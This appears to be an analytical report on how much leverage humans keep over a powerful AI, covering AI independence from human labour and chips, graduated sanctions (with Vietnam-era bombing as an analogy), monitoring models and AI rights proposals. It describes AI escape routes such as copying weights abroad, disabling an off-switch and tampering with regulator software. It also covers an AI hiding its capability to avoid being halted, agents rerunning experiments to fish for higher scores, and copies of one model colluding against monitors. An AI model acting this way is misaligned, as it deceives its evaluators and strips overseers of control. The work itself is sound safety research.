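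Repair is probably the harder of the two problems for independence. A factory can use a clever robot that often breaks down if people are nearby to fix it. An AI without people would need robots to repair its robots and make the spare parts. Lee concedes that frequent breakdowns wouldn't matter much if an AI needed only a thousand robots, but both of them think it would need millions.

Chip factories pose a different difficulty, because their workers know things that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep each machine working. Cotra replies that chip makers have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since they can't keep up with demand. A sufficiently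 intelligent AI might also work it out from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first.

Cotra's reply is stronger for chip-making than for the thousands of less profitable trades that supply it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those trades at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Nobody yet knows whether physical skills will spread so easily from one trade to another.

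### AI research without researchers

AI may come to need human researchers less before it can do without electricians. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Their rough guess was that AI contributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

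*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative.

Speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment in which two AI agents tried to invent a new training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Neither agent had seen the human technique, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The better agent achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, mostly by adapting older ideas, and the other achieved no real improvement.

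Newer models that had probably been trained on the published paper did better, but still didn't match its results. This suggests that both coming up with an idea and carrying it out remain difficult for them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating its own research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast. The experiment covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole.

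The two findings are consistent if AI now does much of the work but people still do some essential parts. In that case, research would slow greatly or stop without people. Faster research could still raise θ later by producing AI that can run robots and chip factories. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that simple extrapolation, with each acceleration leading to the next, implies superintelligence within a year. A superintelligence that appeared that soon would at first still depend on people for electricity and chips, so they would keep much of their present leverage until it found replacements.

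### Would the change be sudden?

Automation could proceed steadily while independence (θ) stayed near zero. Suppose making a chip takes ten stages and AI does 99 per cent of the work at each, but every stage still needs a person now and then. Without people, the production line soon stops. It would stop almost as soon if AI had taken over nine stages completely and people still had to help at the tenth. θ jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 only when AI can do the last human task.

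Lee expects most industries to spend a long time at a stage where machines do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people do the rest. If so, human leverage would last much longer than one would expect from the automation figures, and it might then disappear quickly. Stockpiles, spare parts and clumsy workarounds would make the loss less abrupt.

An AI's independence also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose robots already run its power stations and repair its buildings, but people still make its chips. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, the AI would average about 95 per cent of its full output over its first year without people, and about 78 per cent over five years. With γ at 0.1, leverage is 0.15 over one year and 0.32 over five.

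In this example, humans who need a quarter of the resources have too little leverage over an AI that plans one year ahead, but enough over one that plans five years ahead. But they would have to withhold chips for years, and the AI could use that time to learn to make its own. In Saklakov's model, patience makes an AI more eager to escape human control, but it also makes the AI give weight to slow losses that a less patient one would ignore.

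The responses on the human ladder would stop working at different times. Within hours, an AI could make withdrawing the model pointless by copying its weights to computers abroad. Building robots that could run a power grid would take far longer. The AI would have escalation dominance only once none of the human responses worked.

Patell and Guest describe a similar requirement for states. Some writers expect powerful AI to give one country a decisive and lasting advantage over all the others. That country would have to keep the harm from its rivals' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below the level of a disaster. A large lead in most kinds of power wouldn't be enough if a rival still had one weapon that could cause that much harm. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a country will be able to limit retaliation this much, because several demanding technical conditions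 would all have to hold.

### How few people would an AI need?

Humans could lose their leverage before an AI can operate entirely without them, because the people it still needs might not act together. Cotra thinks it matters greatly whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. Bribing or threatening tens of millions of workers in secret would be hard. If an AI needed only a few thousand, enough of them might volunteer, and it could coerce others.

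The people might not even need special skills. Cotra and Lee discuss a stage at which the AI has all the necessary knowledge and directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he doubts a thousand workers would be enough, because the tasks are so scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there.

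Mohseni shows why numbers alone don't give people leverage. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, each has a reason to ask for slightly less than the others, until none of them gets more than it would have had without a deal. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. Today the makers of advanced chips have much more of it than the millions of people whose work others could do.

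In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's essential supplies. Members of this group stay better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if it doesn't care about them. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal to stay better off when it is only 50 per cent independent. Mohseni attributes the difference to the assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Those assumptions are plausible for people whom an AI can easily replace with other people.

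A government or company with a monopoly on chips might therefore be able to deter an AI from harming the monopolist's interests while doing little to protect anyone else's. Most people could then have no leverage over the AI, even if humans had plenty in total.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Capability tests may give poor warning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An AI may also have a reason to do badly on purpose. Mohseni considers a rule under which humans halt any AI that they know to be highly capable. If continuing has a value of 100 to the AI, and evaluators would catch it hiding its ability 60 per cent of the time, it gains by hiding whenever the burden of doing so is less than 40 on the same scale.

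In Mohseni's model, even an AI with good values has a reason to hide its ability if it wants to keep running. Hiding ability is therefore no evidence of bad intentions, and a low score is weak evidence of low ability. The problem comes from basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, which Mohseni advises against.

In Owen and Bye's experiment, by contrast, both agents made their methods look better than they were by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a higher score. One agent described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Evaluators may therefore have to deal with results that are too high as well as results that are too low.

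Even people with good access to a company can take a while to recognise that it has met a capability threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI research that includes progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November 2026 the company said it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

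METR also looked back at the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published almost four months later, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A four-month delay could matter a great deal if progress keeps accelerating, though it would matter little for a change that takes decades.

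An AI's independence from people should be easier to observe than its capability, because a model can deliberately fail a test more easily than anyone can hide a chip factory. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people. Cotra wants researchers to list what people and robots do at each stage of the whole chain of production, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. Cotra and Lee would also track the quality, cost and number of humanoid robots.

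Such a count could still miss the threshold. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential. An AI might also be able to run a power grid before anybody lets it. Its measured independence would then be low but could rise as fast as companies handed over the controls. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

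An AI's intentions are even harder to check. Saklakov warns that determining whether an AI would gain from confrontation may take more computation than is feasible, because it means solving the AI's own planning problem. The mathematical results behind this warning concern the hardest cases, so useful tests of a particular model may still be possible. The results are a good reason to measure a model's dependence on people without waiting for proof.

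### Comparing AI with humans who have AI

So far the humans in these examples have had no AI of their own, which makes them unrealistically weak. People facing a rogue AI would have other AI systems that could find its copies, repair what it damaged and look for flaws in its software. The relevant capability gap is therefore between the rogue AI and the best AI that people can still trust.

This can change the result even when the AI is fully independent. In the earlier example, humans could destroy only one unit of output, so they no longer had enough leverage once the AI's output reached 4. If AI help let them destroy 30 per cent of the rogue's output, however large it became, γ would stay at 0.3, above the 0.25 they need, and they would always have enough leverage.

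An AI that escaped from one company would probably have only a small lead if other companies had similar systems under control. A company's best unreleased model might have a larger lead. A lead of the same number of months is also a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If a developer improves its models at twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals what used to be a year's progress.

The helpers would have to be reliable and different enough from the rogue that they wouldn't join it. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or AIs that one developer runs, might bargain as a single party. Saklakov leaves conflicts among several AIs to future work but suspects that one AI with a reason to seize power could draw the others into a fight.

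Competition among uncaring AIs would protect people much less than help from AIs on their side. If several uncaring AIs wanted human labour, they would bid against one another for it, but none would offer more than the labour was worth to it. When AIs are 90 per cent independent, the labour is worth at most 10 per cent of the resources, too little for people who need a quarter of them.

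## Is graduated response useless against a stronger AI?

Graduated response is useless against an AI with full escalation dominance, but so is every other response, because people would lose at every level of escalation. Starting with the most severe measures would work no better than starting with the mildest. The choice between gradual and sudden measures matters more for an AI that people could still stop today but might not be able to stop next month.

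The case against gradual measures is strongest for an AI like that. A mild first step, such as taking away some of its tools, does the AI little harm. It also warns the AI that people have noticed its misconduct and gives it time to copy its weights elsewhere. The AI can also learn where it is safest from what people leave alone. For example, its developer might cut off every service except the one that hospitals use.

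Suppose an AI will do 100 units of harm unless somebody stops it. Shutting it down now would cost humans 20 and has a 60 per cent chance of working, so it is worth 60 − 20 = 40. They could first try a restriction that costs only 1. But if the restriction fails, the AI will have used the delay to spread. A shutdown will then have only a 30 per cent chance of working and be worth 10. If m is the probability that the restriction works, starting with it is worth

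100m + 10(1 − m) − 1,

which is more than 40 only if m is above about 34 per cent. If the AI couldn't make any use of the delay, the restriction would be worth trying even with m at 2 per cent. So the case against gradual measures depends mostly on what the AI can do with the extra time.

### The bombing of North Vietnam

The United States tried gradual pressure in Operation Rolling Thunder, its bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968. President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to make supporting the communist insurgency in South Vietnam so costly that the North would negotiate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, proposed hitting 94 targets in 13 weeks. Johnson instead approved a campaign that at first stayed well away from Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, expanded slowly and paused 16 times. It did not bring the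 North to terms or keep its troops and supplies out of the South.

Many American officers blamed the gradual approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* argues that it took away the air strikes' impact. Maxwell Taylor, the American ambassador in Saigon, feared that the North Vietnamese saw the early raids as just "a few isolated thunderclaps". Kort's *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968* (2017) describes both sides of the debate and favours the view that gradualism was to blame. North Vietnam had almost 1,000 anti-aircraft guns at likely targets in February 1965, more than 2,200 by that December and more than 8,000 by 1968.

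North Vietnam also built 200 sites for anti-aircraft missiles. The Americans discovered the first ones under construction in April 1965, but Washington didn't allow attacks on any until July. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, had suggested that sparing the sites would signal to the North not to use them. The North used them anyway, and put as many as it could within ten miles of Hanoi, where American rules usually prohibited attacks. Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel, said in 1995 that bombing concentrated at one time would have hurt. Under Johnson, he said, "We had plenty of time to prepare alternate routes and facilities."

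On the other reading, no bombing campaign could have succeeded in those years, whether fast or slow. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, notes that communist forces in the South fought on average only one day a month. In August 1967 they needed 34 tons of supplies a day from outside South Vietnam, less than 1 per cent of what the North imported. American aircraft destroyed much of the North's oil storage in 1966 and attacked its electricity supply and its only steel mill in 1967, but the war went on as before. Johnson also had a reason to go slowly. China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced towards its border, and small steps let him watch for a reaction from Beijing.

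Supporters of a sudden blow often cite December 1972, when President Richard Nixon bombed Hanoi and Haiphong heavily for 11 days and the North agreed to resume talks. Clodfelter replies that the war had changed by then. The North had attacked that spring with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed fuel and ammunition that bombers could cut off. Nixon also wanted much less than Johnson had. He wanted American prisoners back and would accept a settlement that gave South Vietnam only a chance of survival. The agreement he got differed little from the one his negotiators had reached in October.

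Clodfelter has the better argument about whether heavier bombing in 1965 could have won the war. Kort objects that communist forces needed few supplies only until the early 1960s, before large Northern units arrived with heavy weapons, but the 34-ton figure is from 1967. Bui Tin's remark doesn't settle the matter, because a campaign can hurt an enemy without making it give up. The growth of the North's air defences is firmer evidence, and shows that a gradual campaign gives its target time to prepare.

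A slow start may waste the chance to stop an AI that still depends on something people can cut off, but acting faster won't help against one that doesn't. Starting slowly would also be riskier for humans facing a stronger AI than it was for the United States in Vietnam, where the United States was by far the stronger side. North Vietnam took years to build its defences, whereas an AI might copy itself in hours.

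### Which AIs spread

Most AIs that misbehave may be far from dominance. People can still detect and punish them, and sanctions can control how common they become even if the AIs don't fear punishment. Mohseni shows this with a population of AIs in which variants spread faster the more resources they keep.

Suppose an aligned variant, one that cares about people, leaves them a share x_a of the resources and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

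σq < x_a.

The table shows what happens if aligned variants leave people a share of 0.2.

| Chance of detection | Resources removed | Average loss | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Die out |
| 30% | 50% | 0.15 | Spread |
| 30% | 100% | 0.30 | Die out |
| 100% | 10% | 0.10 | Spread |

As the last row shows, a mild sanction can fail even if monitors catch every offender. A policy that takes 10 per cent of the resources for a first offence can work only if it takes much more for later ones. Mild sanctions work especially badly when detection is poor, so a developer that wants to start gently needs good monitoring.

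The formula also implies that monitors must catch a larger share of offenders when aligned AIs are more generous. If aligned variants left people 0.4 instead of 0.2, they would grow more slowly, and monitors who remove half of an offender's resources would have to catch 80 per cent of offenders instead of 40 per cent.

Developers may want to use AIs as monitors, since people can't read everything that AIs do. If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. Mohseni represents this by multiplying the original detection rate, q₀, by the share of the population that is still aligned. Misaligned variants then take over once their share of the population passes

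1 − x_a / (σq₀).

That tipping point is 20 per cent when x_a is 0.2 and σ and q₀ are both 0.5. It would rise to 60 per cent if monitors removed all of an offender's resources. Harsher sanctions would therefore give people more time to notice the problem, but Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

In this model, a sanction is any loss that falls on a misaligned variant, including the loss of customers or a developer's decision to retire it. These sanctions work by changing which AIs are around next year, so nobody has to make a credible threat. But people must be able to take resources away, so σ would be close to zero against a dominant AI. If more capable AIs are better at hiding what they do, q may fall well before any AI becomes dominant.

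### Something left to lose

To deter an AI instead of replacing it, people have to treat it better if it complies than if it doesn't. Suppose an AI would gain 20 from defying its developer and lose 100 from being shut down. The threat of shutdown deters it only if defiance raises the chance of shutdown by more than 20 percentage points. If the developer shuts down 5 per cent of compliant AIs and 60 per cent of defiant ones, the threat works because the difference is 55 points. If the developer shuts down 90 per cent of compliant AIs anyway, even certain shutdown for defiance adds only 10 points, so the AI defies the developer. As in Saklakov's model, such an AI may also have reason to gamble on seizing control.

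A good argument for graduated sanctions is that if the penalty for every offence is deletion, an AI that has committed a small offence loses nothing more by committing a large one. A milder penalty for the small offence leaves the AI with something to lose.

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think AIs today have nothing of this kind. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they point out that the law treats an AI as property, and that a company that finds its AI misaligned will usually want to replace or reprogram it. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

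Promising not to delete AIs might not be enough to change this. Suppose humans keep using an AI for their own ends but guarantee it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if humans could take only 3,999, no guarantee would satisfy both sides, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

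Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might sell an AI computing power in return for a new medicine, and both would gain. In one of their examples, each round of trade is worth 4 to each side, while ending the relationship by force brings a one-time gain of 10. Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, so peace is then worth more.

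Such rights would also make graduated sanctions possible. A court could fine an AI or ban it from some kinds of business. The penalty would be larger the more the offence helped the AI become ungovernable, even if nobody had yet come to harm. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce freely.

### How far would rights work?

The prisoner's dilemma model may overstate the case for AI rights. Salib and Goldstein count everything from retraining to total war as an "attack" and assume that each side attacks with full force. Their model leaves out milder measures, so it can't show that these would fail without rights. They argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict that was otherwise practically certain. But if peace was already likely without rights, giving AIs a way to accumulate wealth could make things worse.

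Even if AIs had rights, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that changing the law early would show AIs that people intend to cooperate. They consider early rights fairly safe, because people would unite to withdraw those rights if AIs tried to seize power and failed. But an AI might use its rights to gain power quietly and wait to seize control until it was likely to succeed.

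Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, because giving those AIs rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." But they expect few AIs to be that strong, because even a very capable AI could gain from hiring people. Suppose an AI's best work is worth 100 an hour, and it takes six minutes to do a repair that would take a person an hour. Hiring the person frees six minutes of the AI's time, worth 10. If the AI becomes ten times more productive at its best work but no faster at repairs, those six minutes are worth 100.

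But an AI may get better at repairs too. If it becomes ten times faster at both, it again saves only 10, which is too little for a person who needs 12 an hour to live. Mohseni points out that the gains from trade also disappear as the AI stops depending on people. In the trading example, if an AI values each year's trade at 90 per cent of the previous year's, permanent trade that brings 4 a year is worth 40 in total, much more than the 10 from attacking. If trade brings only 0.5 a year, it is worth 5 in total, and the AI does better to attack.

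The proposal is therefore most useful for dealing with AIs that are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people. For stronger ones, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people keep the ability to damage them. An off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. They also suggest a device that would cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. This would be an attempt at an undominated rung, and one such rung can protect people on the rungs below it. But an AI could run its existing chips for years, and it would have a strong reason to find and disable the device first.

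### Terms that might outlast human leverage

In Goldstein's example of shifting power, humans fought because nothing would make a stronger AI keep its promises. Mohseni applies the same problem to the decision whether to halt AI development. Humans can halt development and keep their current agreement, or let development continue and make a new agreement when the AI is stronger.

Suppose halting development gives humans 30 and the AI 20. Continuing would produce a total of 200, but the AI would then be strong enough to leave humans only 10, so humans halt. Both sides would do better if development continued and humans got 50 and the AI 150. If the AI could bind itself in advance to that split, humans would let development continue.

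The terms of an agreement might outlast human leverage if something still enforced them, but the AI may later outthink the enforcer. Mohseni argues that any enforcer strong enough to bind such an AI would have to be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. People would then depend on the enforcing AI caring about them, or on having built the constraint correctly, so a binding agreement can't replace alignment. It is still best to negotiate early, because the AI will use whatever bargaining power it has to shape the terms.

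An AI that cared enough about people would not need an enforcer. Suppose an extra unit of resources would add 9 to the AI's own goal or 1 to human welfare. If the AI weights human welfare by α and its own goal by 1 − α, it leaves the unit to people only if α is at least 0.9. If the unit would add 99 to its own goal, α has to be at least 0.99. In Mohseni's example, a moderately aligned AI makes humans more likely to halt development, because it gives them a better deal beforehand and so more to lose.

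Competition among suppliers, which reduces human leverage, also weakens graduated sanctions. If one of three companies that sell computing power cuts an AI off, the AI can buy from the other two, so the sanction does little more than make it switch suppliers. The companies could put real pressure on the AI by acting together.

A monopolist could do so alone, but might protect only its own interests. Mohseni compares this to governments that depend little on citizens' taxes, and such governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. An agreement meant to protect the public would therefore have to bind the supplier as well as the AI.

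### Signals fixed by rule

William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, complained that the slow bombing of the North had communicated weakness. A mild sanction against an AI could also communicate weakness. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) suggest a way for states to control what their signals mean. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a rule for which visible and costly action it will take at each level of resolve. The rule leaves the state free to decide whether to fight.

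Without such a rule, a determined state has to accept a loss large enough to distinguish it from a state that is bluffing. If looking determined is worth 10 to a bluffer, that loss has to be about 10 or more. A binding rule prevents bluffing, so an action with a loss of 1 can convey the same information. The rule can even assign that action to the state that would back down, so that doing nothing signals resolve. Sawada and colleagues suggest setting the rule in law or having an automated system carry it out. They mention the American DEFCON system of military alert levels, which links levels of threat to planned measures, as a partial precedent.

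They compare this with staking a reputation on a public threat. If a state can make backing down harmful enough to itself, the public threat serves it better, although it may commit it to a war. If it can't, the rule gives the state a better result on average and makes war less likely.

A government could use the same idea with AIs by declaring in law, in advance, that suspending an AI's new contracts means the regulator is prepared to shut it down. The AI would then have less reason to mistake a mild first step for weakness. The automatic shutdown that OpenAI wants for severe cases is different because it would fix the response itself.

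The rule works only if its target believes it. An AI might run the software that assesses the regulator's resolve, or tamper with the information that software uses, which a rival state usually couldn't do. A reliable rule would also reveal when the regulator wasn't willing to act, and a misaligned AI could wait for that moment.

The model of Sawada and colleagues also assumes that the defender can leave a challenger worse off by fighting. Following their rule shows the challenger only whether the defender is willing to fight. That could help with an AI that doubts people are willing to use a shutdown that would work. But an AI with copies beyond people's reach could be certain that they would try to shut it down and still continue its challenge.
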